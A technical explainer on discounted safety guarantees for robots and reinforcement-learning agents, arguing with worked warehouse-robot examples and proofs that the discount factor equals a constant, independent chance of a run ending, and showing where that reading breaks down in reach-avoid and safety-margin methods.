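# The discount factor in safety guarantees, read as the chance that a run ends at each step

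## What are a discounted safety guarantee and an episode's end?

A discounted safety guarantee is a proven upper limit on a system's risk of failure in which late failures count for less than early ones. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 usually written γ (gamma), determines how much less. People who verify robots or train software agents by trial and error use such guarantees mostly because the discounted figure is easier to compute than the plain probability of failure. The discounted figure is also the plain probability of failure for a run (many papers say "episode") that has the same chance of ending at every step, whatever the system is doing. Calculations with γ can't show whether real runs end this way.

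### A robot with three states

Suppose a warehouse robot is always in one of three states: normal, degraded (it has a dirty sensor, say) or failed (it has hit something). At each time step, a normal robot becomes degraded with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays normal. A degraded robot recovers with probability 0.10, fails with probability 0.02, and otherwise stays degraded. These numbers are invented. This is a Markov chain, a system that moves at random between states and whose next state depends only on its current one. The same model could describe a software agent that is degraded when it misunderstands its task and failed when it has deleted somebody's files.

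Most systems can also take different actions. Suppose a degraded robot can either continue at full speed, with the odds above, or slow down, which raises its chance of recovery to 0.20 and cuts its chance of failure to 0.01. We can now model the robot as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the next state given each state and action. A policy is a rule that picks the action. Fixing the policy turns the decision process into a Markov chain.

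The unsafe set is the set of states that count as failure, here just one state. The failure time, τ (tau), is the first step at which the system is in the unsafe set, and it is infinite if that never happens. A single visit counts as failure, so a robot that hits a shelf has failed even if it then drives perfectly for a week.

From τ come two ways to measure risk. The undiscounted failure probability is the plain chance that τ is finite, or that τ falls within some stated number of steps. The discounted failure value gives each failure a weight of γ multiplied by itself τ times, and takes the average:

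D(γ) = E[γ^τ], counting zero for runs that never fail.

With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 1 has weight 0.99, a failure at step 100 has weight 0.37, and a failure at step 1,000 has almost none. A discounted guarantee is a proof that D(γ) ≤ δ for some small δ. For the robot, starting from normal, the figures come out like this:

| When degraded, the robot | Fails within 100 steps | Fails within 1,000 steps | Ever fails | D(0.99) |
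|---|---|---|---|---|
| carries on | 0.134 | 0.787 | 1 | 0.124 |
| slows down | 0.043 | 0.365 | 1 | 0.041 |

Given unlimited time, both robots are certain to fail, because failure always remains possible for each of them. The careful one lasts 2,200 steps on average and the other 650, but the undiscounted chance of ever failing is 1 for both, so it can't be used to choose between them. Their discounted values can, because they differ by a factor of three.

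### Why people discount

The values in the last column solve a pair of equations. Write v(normal) and v(degraded) for the discounted failure value from each starting state. For the robot that carries on,

v(normal) = γ × [0.99 v(normal) + 0.01 v(degraded)]

v(degraded) = γ × [0.10 v(normal) + 0.88 v(degraded) + 0.02]

where the final 0.02 is the chance of failing at once, times the value 1 of having failed.

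Two equations in two unknowns are easy to solve. A real robot may have millions of states, with a choice of actions in each, so engineers instead guess the values, put the guess into the right-hand side, read off new values on the left, and repeat. Each pass multiplies by γ, so the largest error shrinks by at least that factor. Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. At γ = 0.99, a thousand passes reduce a starting error of 1 to less than 0.00005. There is only one solution, because a pass leaves any solution unchanged but would bring two different solutions closer together, which is a contradiction. The lecture notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* (2024) prove the same for discounted costs in any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions.

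Without the discount, the equations can have more than one solution. Suppose a repair closes off the robot's route from degraded to failed, so that it stays degraded. Both values should now be zero, and for any γ below 1 that is the only solution. With γ = 1, the equations also hold for any other two equal values, such as 0.5 for both or 1 for both.

In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) wanted agents to stay safe while adapting to new tasks. Their equations for the probability of staying safe forever do not in general contract, so they added a discount factor to get a unique solution. In *λ-Reachability*, which aims to predict falls and collisions in humanoid robots, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give the same reason for discounting in earlier methods, though their equation tracks a safety margin instead of a probability.

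Discounting also protects the answer against small errors in the model. If the repair was slightly imperfect and left a degraded robot with a 0.0001 chance of failing at each step, the probability of ever failing would jump from 0 to 1, while D(0.99) would rise from 0 to about 0.0008. An engineer who estimates these chances from test data can never rule out an error of 0.0001, so the probability of ever failing is close to worthless here, but D(0.99) is still informative. In *Model checking discounted temporal properties*, De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2005) criticized true-or-false verdicts in general because a tiny change in the model can reverse them. The protection weakens as γ approaches 1. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), for instance, an error in the safety equation can change the answer by up to that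 error divided by 1−γ.

### Stopping came first

Both advantages are mathematical conveniences that give γ no meaning outside the calculation. Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) set out what Solan and Vieille (2015), in an article also titled *Stochastic games*, describe as the first general dynamic model of a game. Two players move between states. At each state they choose their moves at the same time, one pays the other, and their choices affect which state comes next. In place of a discount factor, this older theory used something more concrete, a non-zero chance of the game ending at each step, whatever the players chose (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). Play therefore stops eventually with probability 1, and the expected total payment is finite.

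That chance of ending served the same purpose as γ does now. Kalogiannis (2021) explains the argument in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*. The probability of ending depends on the state and on both players' moves. Call the smallest of these probabilities s. If no single payment exceeds M, the expected total is at most M/s. Each pass through the game's equations multiplies errors by at most 1−s, so the equations have a unique solution, as they do for the robot.

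Gimbert and Zielonka (2004), in *Discounting infinite games but how and why?*, explain how a chance of ending becomes a discount, using a slightly simpler version of Shapley's game in which that chance depends only on the state. Suppose the game stops with probability α(s) on each visit to state s. The expected total payoff is then the same as in a game that never stops, but where each visit to s multiplies all later payments by 1−α(s). So Shapley's game has, in effect, a separate discount factor for every state. Later authors found that the separate factors added little but clutter, and a single γ became universal.

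A single γ makes the chance that a run ends at the next step the same in every state and after every action. This simplification was probably reasonable for the theory of payoffs, but it matters more for the warehouse. Under Shapley's condition, a degraded robot could be more likely than a healthy one to be off the floor by the next step, as a sensible supervisor would surely want.

The two forms also describe different events, even where they give the same number. Gimbert and Zielonka's *Perfect Information Stochastic Priority Games* compares them. In the first, the environment can stop the play, whereas in the second, play goes on forever and the discount is part of the payoff.

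### A run that ends at random

Later work continued to read discounting as a chance of stopping at each step. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996), a survey of how agents learn by trial and error, gives three ways to understand γ: as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a mathematical trick to keep an infinite sum finite. *Death and Discounting* (Shwartz, 2001) takes the second literally and treats the discount factor as a model of the process's random lifetime. Li and colleagues prove a version for safety. If the episode ends after each step with probability 1−γ, their discounted value is exactly the probability that no violation happens before the episode ends. The failure value D(γ) is the probability that failure comes before the episode ends.

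It helps to see what such runs look like. Let T be the stopping time, the step at which the run ends for reasons other than failure. Each run still going has the same chance of ending, the stopping rate 1−γ, so

P(T = t) = (1−γ)γ^t, for t = 0, 1, 2, and so on.

If nothing failed, the length of a run would follow a geometric distribution. At γ = 0.99, the average run would last 99 steps, but about half of all runs would end before step 69, and about one in twenty would reach step 300.

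The distribution also has no memory. A run that has reached step 300 will last another 99 steps on average, the same as a run that has just begun. Few working arrangements are like that. For example, a robot seven hours into an eight-hour shift has one hour left. Kaelbling and colleagues recommend a model with a fixed number of steps for a system with a hard deadline.

The ending also can't depend on what the robot is doing. Li and colleagues make this a condition of their result, requiring T to be independent of the process under control. If the supervisor calls the robot in because it looks unsteady, the condition fails, whatever the average length of the runs.

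### Caring less, or expecting the run to be over

Discounting had a different justification when it reached verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove how a system will behave. In *Discounting the future in systems theory*, de Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003) considered systems that never terminate. Their main argument was that people are less troubled by a possible bug in the far future than by a possible bug today, and that a theory of systems should reflect this. They also cited the advantages already described, robustness to small changes and values that a computer can find to any precision.

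De Alfaro's *Quantitative Verification and Control via the Mu-Calculus*, from the same year, assigns the value α^k to a path that reaches the target set after k steps, which is γ^τ in different notation. De Alfaro also objects that ordinary verification counts a goal as achieved even when the system reaches it long after its reasonable life expectancy. This is a different reason for discounting, since a late event matters less here because the system may not last that long.

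The two ideas lead to the same formula, so they are easy to confuse. An extreme case shows the difference. Suppose a software fault makes the robot crash at exactly step 300 of every run. At γ = 0.99, the robot's discounted failure value is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so it passes a guarantee with δ = 0.05.

If γ stands for how much people care, the guarantee reflects a decision to give a crash at step 300 about a twentieth of the weight of a crash now. That looks hard to defend for injuries, since a person standing in the aisle at step 300 suffers the same broken leg. But no record of the robot's behaviour could prove the decision false, and the robot still crashes in every run that reaches step 300.

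If γ is the chance that the run continues at each step, the guarantee means that only about one run in twenty reaches step 300, so only about one in twenty ends in a crash. This is much more useful to know, but it is also a claim about how long runs in the warehouse last, which a logbook could refute. If the staff leave the robot on all day and a day is a thousand steps, it crashes every day, so 0.049 is not the actual risk of a crash.

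In practice the two reasons can overlap. Someone may worry less about a bug ten years away because engineers will probably have replaced the system by then. In that case the weight given to the bug depends on a forecast about replacement, and γ should match that forecast.

Chen and colleagues briefly mention that γ can be read as the probability that an episode continues at each step. For the warehouse robot, with γ = 0.99, this means that one in a hundred of the runs still going must end at every step, whether the robot is normal or degraded, and whether it is in its first minute or its tenth hour. Whether this reading fits the robot depends on who or what ends its runs, and whether they end at the rate γ implies.

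## Why does discounting give the same number as stopping at random?

Discounting weights a failure at step n by γ^n. If a run ends with probability 1−γ at each step, its chance of lasting until step n is also γ^n. The average is therefore the same whether we count every failure at step n as γ^n of a failure, or count it in full but only in the fraction γ^n of runs that last that long. The proof follows this argument and spells out what it assumes about the robot, its policy and whoever ends the runs.

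### The proof

Imagine that nobody ever stops the robot, and let τ be the step at which it then fails. Separately, draw a stopping time T from the geometric distribution, P(T = n) = (1−γ)γ^n for n = 0, 1, 2, and so on. A run gets as far as step n if T is at least n, which has probability

P(T ≥ n) = (1−γ)(γ^n + γ^(n+1) + γ^(n+2) + …) = γ^n.

The robot fails during its run if τ ≤ T. Add up the chances over every step n at which that could happen:

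P(τ ≤ T) = Σ P(τ = n and T ≥ n), because each run has one failure time at most

= Σ P(τ = n) × P(T ≥ n), because T is independent of the robot

= Σ P(τ = n) × γ^n, because the stopping rate is constant

= E[γ^τ] = D(γ), by definition.

A robot that never fails adds nothing to the sum, and it counts for zero in D(γ) too.

Li and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the chance of staying safe. Their discounted safety value is 1−γ times the sum, over all t, of γ^t times the chance that the system is still safe at step t. Since (1−γ)γ^t is the chance that the run ends at step t, the value is the chance that the system is still safe when the run ends, P(τ > T), which equals 1−D(γ).

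Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) showed the same identity 17 years earlier in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, which studies how a system can reach a good set of states before a bad one, as when an aircraft tries to reach its destination without a collision. In one variant, they discount the reward for arriving. They introduce an independent geometric stopping time and show, by exchanging the order of two sums, that the discounted value equals the expected number of arrivals up to that time. Because the process halts on arrival, that number is 0 or 1, so its expected value is the probability of arriving by that time. The result for safety follows from treating the unsafe set as the destination and dropping the set to be avoided.

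More generally, the expected total reward up to a geometric stopping time equals the expected discounted reward with no stopping. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) credits this result to Puterman's 1994 textbook. The safety version is the special case in which the only reward is 1, received on first reaching the unsafe set.

### The robot with a fourth state

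The argument also works one step at a time. Take the warehouse robot that carries on at full speed when degraded, with γ = 0.99, and give it a fourth state called "ended". At each step the run ends with probability 0.01, and otherwise the robot moves as before, so all its old probabilities shrink by a factor of 0.99:

| From | To normal | To degraded | To failed | To ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
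| normal | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.01 |
| degraded | 0.0990 | 0.8712 | 0.0198 | 0.01 |

Once the robot enters "failed" or "ended", it stays there. There is no discounting in this table, so we can compute the plain probability of ever reaching "failed".

The quickest way to fail is to go from normal to degraded to failed in two steps. In the original chain, this path has probability 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, and discounting multiplies this by 0.99² to give 0.000196. In the new chain, it has probability 0.0099 × 0.0198, which is also 0.000196. Every other path to failure works the same way, with one factor of γ for each step.

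For the full answer, the discounted equations for the original chain give v(degraded) = 0.2489 and v(normal) = 0.1238. We can check the second figure in the new chain by counting steps instead. Let a and b be the average numbers of steps that a run starting from normal spends in the normal and degraded states. Then

a = 1 + 0.9801a + 0.0990b

b = 0.0099a + 0.8712b

which gives a = 81.36 and b = 6.25. Each degraded step carries a 0.0198 chance of failing next, so the run fails with probability 6.25 × 0.0198 = 0.1238. Each step in either state carries a 0.01 chance of ending, so the run ends safely with probability 87.62 × 0.01 = 0.8762. Out of 1,000 runs, about 124 finish in a collision and 876 don't.

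*Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (Grover, Křetínský and colleagues, 2020) states the equivalence in this form and shows why it is useful. The paper's algorithm computes upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching a target and gradually tightens both. For the upper bound to converge, every run must eventually reach either the target or a sink, a set of states from which the target can't be reached. In systems as general as the paper's, no algorithm can always check whether this holds. With discounting, no check is needed, because a run that has a fixed chance of entering the sink at every step must eventually enter it unless it reaches the target first.

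This also explains why the undiscounted equations for the repaired robot allowed false answers such as 0.5 for both states. That robot could move between normal and degraded forever, and the equations alone don't determine a probability for a run that never ends. When every run must end, the equations have only one solution, which is the correct one.

### Can a run end before its first move?

When T starts from 0, one run in a hundred ends before the robot moves. Starting the count at 1 instead, with P(T = n) = (1−γ)γ^(n−1), avoids this. Every run then gets one more step, P(T ≥ n) becomes γ^(n−1), and the chance of failure rises to D(γ)/γ.

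Ties raise a similar question. If the robot hits a shelf on the very step at which the run ends, does the run count as a failure? The proof above says yes. Chatterjee and colleagues' calculations imply that such a tie has probability (1−γ)D(γ), so leaving ties out would lower the answer to γD(γ). For the robot starting from normal, the four possible conventions give:

| Earliest possible stopping time | Ties count as failures | Ties don't count |
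|---|---|---|
| 0 | D(γ) = 0.1238 | γD(γ) = 0.1226 |
| 1 | D(γ)/γ = 0.1251 | D(γ) = 0.1238 |

It is easy to make a mistake about whether an event at step T itself counts. Chatterjee and colleagues start T at 0 and count arrivals at step T, but then describe the result as the probability of arriving strictly before T, which is smaller by a factor of γ. Li and colleagues avoid this by counting a run as safe only if τ is greater than T, so a run with τ = T is a failure. The choice changes the answer by about 1% at γ = 0.99, which is less than the likely error in any of the robot's probabilities, but by a factor of two in a coarse model with γ = 0.5.

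### What the proof needs

The match depends mainly on the stopping time being independent of everything else about the run. This is a stronger condition than having run lengths that look geometric, because it also covers facts that nobody can see. Suppose a software fault that crashes a robot at step 300 affects half the fleet, and nobody knows which half. For a robot picked at random, D(0.99) is half of 0.049, or about 0.025. About one run in twenty lasts to step 300. The crash rate is zero if all those long runs are on sound robots, and 0.049, twice the discounted figure, if they are all on faulty ones. The recorded run lengths could be exactly geometric in both cases.

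In Li and colleagues' setting, the hidden fact is the task, which the system draws at random at the start of each episode and the agent has to identify. Their condition therefore rules out harder tasks having longer episodes. A log of finished runs can't fully settle whether independence holds, because when a run ends safely we don't learn when the robot would have failed. Evidence for independence has to come from knowing how the runs end, for instance that a scheduler picks the moment at random.

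Stopping can also depend on things everyone can see. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* warns that a single γ may misrepresent runs whose ending depends on the state or the action, as with the supervisor and the unsteady robot.

The policy must not have access to T in advance either, because its choices affect τ, and τ would then depend on T. Suppose a robot chooses between two routes at the start. The short one has a 50% chance of a collision at step 1 and is safe afterwards. The long one ends in a certain collision at step 100. With γ = 0.99, their discounted failure values are 0.495 and 0.366, so a robot without access to T fails in at most 49.5% of runs. A badly designed robot with access to T could take the long route whenever the run would last at least 100 steps, and the short one otherwise. It would fail in 67.8% of runs, so a discounted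 guarantee of 0.5 would be false as a bound on how many of those runs fail. A software agent that can read its own time limit has access to T in this way. If the agent can also decide when to finish, its policy affects T directly, and independence fails again.

Knowing that the run is still going does no harm, because geometric stopping has no memory.

The proof uses the constant stopping rate only to replace P(T ≥ n), the chance that the run lasts to step n, with γ^n. For any other independent stopping time, the rest of the proof still holds if we keep P(T ≥ n), but the result is no longer D(γ).

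Finally, failure must count only once. If a failed robot stays failed and the model adds 1 for every step it spends in that state, the discounted total is D(γ)/(1−γ), or about 12.4 for the robot above. This is the average number of failed steps per run if runs continue after a failure, not a probability. It may be useful if the concern is how long a robot blocks an aisle.

Designers can prevent repeated counting by ending the calculation at the first failure or by adding a switch to the formula. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use a switch for a different event, a robot's safe return to a region where a simple controller can keep it safe. They multiply the reward at each step by a factor that is 1 until the robot first enters either that region or the unsafe set, and 0 afterwards. The robot's movements in their setting are not random, so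 a robot that returns safely after N steps scores exactly γ^N. Under the stopping interpretation, the only randomness behind that score is in when the run ends.

### Every policy at once

The proof holds for any policy, because it needs only a failure time with some distribution, and every policy produces one. The policy can choose actions at random or use the robot's full history as well as its current state. For example, a robot could continue at full speed through its first two spells of degradation and slow down in every later one, and D(γ) would still be its chance of failing before the run ends. Chatterjee and colleagues explicitly allow policies that use the whole history of states and actions.

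For every policy that doesn't know when the random stop will come, D(γ) equals the probability of failing before the stop. The two quantities therefore have the same maximum and minimum over these policies, and the same policies achieve them. A proof that D(γ) ≤ δ for every policy also proves that the probability of failing before the stop is at most δ for all of them. This is useful because guarantees often have to cover a controller that nobody has fully inspected. For the warehouse robot at γ = 0.99, any controller's chance of failing during a run lies between 0.041, if it always slows down when degraded, and 0.124, if it always carries on.

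In Li and colleagues' equation for the best case, the value of a safe state is 1−γ, the chance that the run ends there, plus γ times the expected value of the next state under the best action. An unsafe state has value zero.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), which studies agents that avoid needless side effects, also uses the best case. It defines the discounted reachability of a state as the largest value of E[γ^N] that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps needed to reach the state. By the same proof, this is the best possible chance of reaching the state before a random stop. As γ approaches 1, runs become so long that the stop hardly matters, and the paper shows that discounted reachability tends to the best possible chance of ever reaching the state. For example, the warehouse robot that carries on is certain to fail eventually,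 so its discounted failure value tends to 1, rising from 0.12 at γ = 0.99 to 0.60 at γ = 0.999.

### The same average, but a different spread

The equality concerns averages and nothing else. For any one run, γ^τ is a score between 0 and 1, while "failed before stopping" is either true or false. The robot that always crashes at step 300, again with γ = 0.99, shows how far apart these can be:

| | Score γ^τ | Failed before stopping (1 = yes, 0 = no) |
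|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.216 |
| Median | 0.049 | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 0.049 | 1 |
| Average over the worst 5% of runs | 0.049 | 0.98 |

The last row is a tail-risk measure, the kind banks and some robot designers use when they care more about bad outcomes than the average. By that measure, the discounted robot's risk looks mild, while the stopped robot is almost certain to end in disaster in its worst runs.

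Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, make the point with costs. Their example has one state, no decisions and a cost of 0.2 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total cost is exactly 2. If there is no discount and the process continues with probability 0.9 after each step, the total cost is still 2 on average, but one run in ten costs only 0.2 and about one in twenty costs 6 or more. They then apply the entropic risk measure,

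−(1/β) log E[exp(−β × return)],

where the return is minus the total cost, and a larger β means a stronger aversion to bad outcomes. As β approaches 0 this becomes the ordinary average, −2 in both cases. The discounted figure stays at −2 for every β. The figure for random stopping gets worse as β rises. Working through the formula gives about −6.1 at β = 0.5, and minus infinity once β exceeds about 0.53.

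The difference also changes what a cautious agent should do. Under discounting, the best policy for this risk measure can change over time, whereas Su and colleagues show that a fixed policy can be best under random stopping. This is probably because discounting shrinks later losses. At γ = 0.99, a loss of 100 at step 300 counts as a loss of about 5, and even a very cautious agent may be willing to gamble over 5. With random stopping, the loss is still 100 if the run gets that far, so the agent has no reason to become less careful.

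Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, prove a general version of the shrinking effect. For a broad class of risk-averse preferences, an agent that discounts ranks its later actions almost as if it were indifferent to risk. They argue for choosing the discount and the attitude to risk separately. In a small grid world with six destinations, they combine three attitudes to risk with two kinds of discounting, and a different destination is best under each of the six combinations.

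For a safety guarantee, tail risk has to be calculated from the yes-or-no event. The probability of such an event fixes its whole distribution, so if the proof shows that D(γ) ≤ δ, the share of failures among the worst fraction q of runs is at most δ/q, or 1 if that is smaller. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee allows all of the worst 5% of runs to end in a collision. Calculating the tail risk of γ^τ instead could give a much lower number, but it would describe a robot that never stops and whose collisions count for less the later they happen.

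## Which safety methods rely on this reading, and is it exact in them?

The identity just proved concerns one quantity, the discounted chance of reaching a set of states for the first time. Engineers also use discount factors in formulas that track distances, count violations or check logical rules, and several papers on these methods also explain γ as the chance that the run continues. This reading is exact for learned probabilities and for single rules that expire at random. A discounted count of violations gives only an upper limit on the chance of failing before the run stops, and that limit can be far above the actual chance. For safety margins, the reading holds only in special cases, and the error can make a robot look safe when it is bound to fail.

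### Learned probabilities

The simplest methods train a neural network to predict the chance of reaching somewhere bad, or somewhere good. Li and colleagues' safety value is one of them. Another is the safe-arrival value of Yun and colleagues, which scores a robot's return to its safe region. The value is 1 inside that region and 0 in the unsafe set, and everywhere else it satisfies

V(state) = γ × E[V(next state)].

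Yun and colleagues prove that this value is the probability that a run reaches the region without failing first and before it stops at an independent, geometrically distributed time. So the termination reading is exact, apart from the network's error in learning the value.

They use this value only to train a backup policy that steers the robot home, and their safety guarantee doesn't depend on it. A separate layer checks each proposed action and adjusts it so that the backup policy could still bring the robot home in time. The resulting theorem covers every step, with no discount, provided the model of the robot's movements is right. In a simulated drone task, removing this layer after training cut the share of safe runs from 100% to zero. A better-trained backup policy makes the drone's behavior less conservative, because the drone can recover from more states (84% of the relevant ones,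 against 60% for a hand-designed policy).

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does use the discounted value as a certificate. It starts from the same equation, with a goal in place of the safe region. The solution can never exceed the true chance of reaching the goal safely, so a value of 0.9 proves that the chance is at least 0.9. But the value can be much too low. Suppose a warehouse robot drives for 100 steps to a charging dock, where nothing can hit it. At the last step it docks safely with probability 0.95, and otherwise hits the frame. At γ = 0.99, the value at the start is 0.95 × 0.366, or 0.348. This is the correct chance of docking before a random stop, but it is far below the robot's actual chance of docking, which is 0.95.

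Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the average of γ^N over successful runs, where N is the number of steps to the goal. Here that average is 0.366, and the division gives back 0.95. The correction is exact in principle for this equation, but the average has to come from observed successes, so the corrected figure is an estimate and no longer a proven bound. In their tests on FrozenLake, a toy problem in which an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it, the uncorrected values were substantially more conservative, and the corrected ones came closer to the true probabilities.

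The equation also proved hard to learn from, because a network gets no useful signal until the agent happens to reach the goal. The main method replaces the zeros and ones with shaped scores: −M at the goal, +M in the unsafe set, and positive scores elsewhere that can vary with position. With the correction applied to both versions, agents trained with the shaped scores reached their goals in 78–94% of runs across four simulated tasks, compared with 32–47% for those trained with the plain equation.

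The shaped value has a different meaning because a collision now cancels out a success. For the docking robot, the rescaled value is 0.366 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.329. That is still a valid lower bound on 0.95, but it isn't the probability of any single event, so only the version with zeros and ones keeps the exact reading. The correction turns 0.329 into 0.90 rather than 0.95. Yun and colleagues prefer zeros and ones for the related reason that shaped scores make the result depend on their scale and geometry. The two groups used different tasks, so their experiments don't settle which version is easier to train.

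### Safety margins

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, starts from a safety margin g. This could be the distance in metres from the robot to the nearest shelf, and it is negative if the two overlap. The value of a state is the smallest margin along the path ahead, assuming the best possible control. If the smallest margin is positive, the robot never touches a shelf. The value satisfies

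V = min(g, V(next)),

where "next" is the state after the best action. Like the undiscounted equations for the repaired robot, this one has false solutions, since any constant below every margin also satisfies it. Solving it on a grid is practical only for systems with up to about five continuous variables.

To make the problem suitable for reinforcement learning, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted version. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as

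V = (1−γ)g + γ min(g, V(next)).

Hsu and colleagues explain such discounts as random stopping. At each step, the episode ends with probability 1−γ, in which case only the current margin counts. Otherwise, the calculation continues. On this reading, V should be the average, over random stopping times, of the smallest margin seen before the stop.

Consider a robot whose brakes have failed, so that it will certainly crash in n steps. Let the margin be +1 until the crash and −1 from then on. The value at the crash is −1, and each step further back gives V = (1−γ) + γV(next). The gap between V and 1 therefore starts at 2 and shrinks by a factor of γ per step, so

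V = 1 − 2γ^n.

Since γ^n is the chance that the run lasts until the crash, this is the average smallest margin before a random stop. But users of the method classify a state as safe when its value is positive, and here a positive value means only that the chance of crashing before the stop is below one half. With γ = 0.9, every state seven or more steps from a certain crash is classified as safe. The threshold is 69 steps with γ = 0.99 and 693 with γ = 0.999.

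The same problem arises with the warehouse robot from the earlier sections. If we score it +1 until it fails and −1 afterwards, and average over its possible next states, then V = 1 − 2D(γ). At γ = 0.99, V is 0.75, well above zero, even though the robot is certain to fail eventually.

Even "below one half" depends on how the designer scores a crash. If the margin after a crash is −99 instead of −1, the value is 1 − 100γ^n, and a positive value means that the chance of crashing before the stop is below 1%. With realistic margins, the value can also be positive when a crash is likely. For example, suppose the margin is a robot's distance from a wall, the robot slides towards the wall at 0.1 metres per step, and a crash leaves it overlapping the wall by 0.1 metres. At γ = 0.99, the value is already positive 14 steps from the wall, where the chance of hitting the wall before a random stop is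 0.87. The average is positive because the few runs that stop early score well above zero, while the many that reach the wall score only slightly below it.

In these examples the discounted equation at least computes the intended average, but it stops doing so when margins rise again after a close call. For example, a robot squeezes past a shelf with a margin of 0.2, enters open floor where the margin is 1, and crashes with a margin of −1 exactly 100 steps after entering it. Its value on entering the open floor is 1 − 2 × 0.366 = 0.268. At the shelf, the equation takes the minimum of 0.2 and 0.268, so the value there is 0.2, the same as if there were no crash. The true average of the smallest margin before a random stop is −0.23.

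The equation wrongly averages before taking the minimum. The correct calculation takes the smallest margin in each possible run and then averages these. This never gives a higher answer, so whenever the two differ, the equation overestimates the safety margin. The two answers are equal if the margin never rises during any possible run, as with the runaway robot.

The problem is worse when movement is random, because Fisac and colleagues' equation is for systems that move predictably. Adapting it by averaging over next states can hide the risk of a collision. For example, a robot with a margin of 0.4 might be equally likely to collide at the next step, for a margin of −1, or to escape to open floor, with a permanent margin of 2. The average of the next values is 0.5, and the minimum of 0.4 and 0.5 is 0.4, so the even chance of an immediate collision has no effect on the value.

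### Keeping the error on the safe side

Hsu and colleagues knew that the earlier equation could err on the dangerous side, and they avoided this by changing the task. Their robot must reach a target as well as stay out of trouble. They use two scores, where negative is good: l is negative only in the target, and g is positive only in the unsafe set. Their equation is

V = (1−γ) max(l, g) + γ max(g, min(l, V(next))),

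and a state passes if its value is zero or below. If the run ends now, the first term applies, and a robot that hasn't reached the target gets a bad score. An early stop therefore counts against the robot, whereas in Fisac and colleagues' equation it counts in the robot's favour.

The crash example can be reversed here. Suppose the robot is certain to reach the target safely in n steps, with l = +1 until it arrives and −1 on arrival, and g = −1 throughout. Its value is again 1 − 2γ^n, but now a positive value means rejection. At γ = 0.99 the equation accepts the robot if it is at most 68 steps from the target. From 69 steps on, it rejects a robot that would arrive safely every time, which is wasteful but not dangerous.

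Hsu and colleagues prove that, for any system that moves predictably, every state that passes allows a safe arrival, whatever the discount factor γ. Raising γ can only add passing states, and under mild conditions their set approaches the full set of states that allow a safe arrival as γ approaches 1.

The theorem covers the error from discounting but not the error from learning. In experiments, neural networks trained on the equation wrongly predicted success at rates of 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars, 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% in a pursuit game. For the cars, simulating the learned policy from each state and trusting the result instead of the network reduced the rate to zero. This works as long as the simulator is accurate.

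A method can also keep the set of safe states exact at any γ by using scores that discounting can't turn from bad to good. If a path that fails gets a positive score and any other path gets exactly zero, multiplying by γ^n shrinks the score of a late failure but never makes it zero. Yun and colleagues prove the equivalent for safe arrival. When nothing moves at random, their value is positive exactly where the policy arrives safely, for every γ between 0 and 1. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar aim. It builds a value from a running cost and proves that it is negative exactly at the states from which the system can reach a given target set in the time allowed. It then connects this value to a discounted update that contracts, and checks the learned values against a numerical solution on a standard benchmark.

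These results keep the set exact by testing whether a number is zero, so small errors can change the result. At γ = 0.99, a crash 1,000 steps away contributes about 0.00004, which is likely to be lost in a neural network's approximation error. The test is also of little use for systems that move at random. Both versions of the warehouse robot can fail from every state, so the test rejects both.

### Discounted costs

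The predominant approach in safe reinforcement learning, according to Yun and colleagues, is to let an agent maximize its reward subject to a limit on some measure of harm. A common measure is the expected discounted cost,

C(γ) = E[c(s₀) + γc(s₁) + γ²c(s₂) + …],

where c is 1 in the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere. If runs stop at random, C(γ) is exactly the average number of unsafe steps per run. A run with any unsafe steps has at least one, so the chance of failing before the stop is at most C(γ). The two are equal only if counting ends at the first violation.

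The gap between the expected number of unsafe steps, C, and the probability of failure, D, depends on what happens after a failure. For the robot that carries on when degraded, D(0.99) is 0.124. If somebody rights it after each collision and it returns to normal one step later, C(0.99) is 0.141, which approximates the probability fairly well. If it stays failed and the count continues, C(0.99) is 12.4, as before, which is useless as a limit on a probability. The same limit on C can also allow very different patterns of harm. For example, an average of 0.1 unsafe steps per run could mean a one-step collision in a tenth of runs or a ten-step blockage in a hundredth of them.

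Counting bad steps can lead an agent to prefer the wrong action. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with a discount factor of 0.8. An agent can take a route that always passes through a bad state for one step before reaching the goal, or one that usually avoids bad states but has probability p of trapping it in one forever. To maximize its chance of reaching the goal without touching a bad state, the agent should always take the second route. If p = 0.1, a penalty above 0.16 for each bad step makes it do so, but if p = 0.3, no penalty is large enough. When a run has a 20% chance of ending at each step, a trapped agent spends five steps in the bad state on average. With p = 0.3, the second route therefore averages 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 bad steps, so the agent prefers the first route, which has only one bad step but is certain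 to include it.

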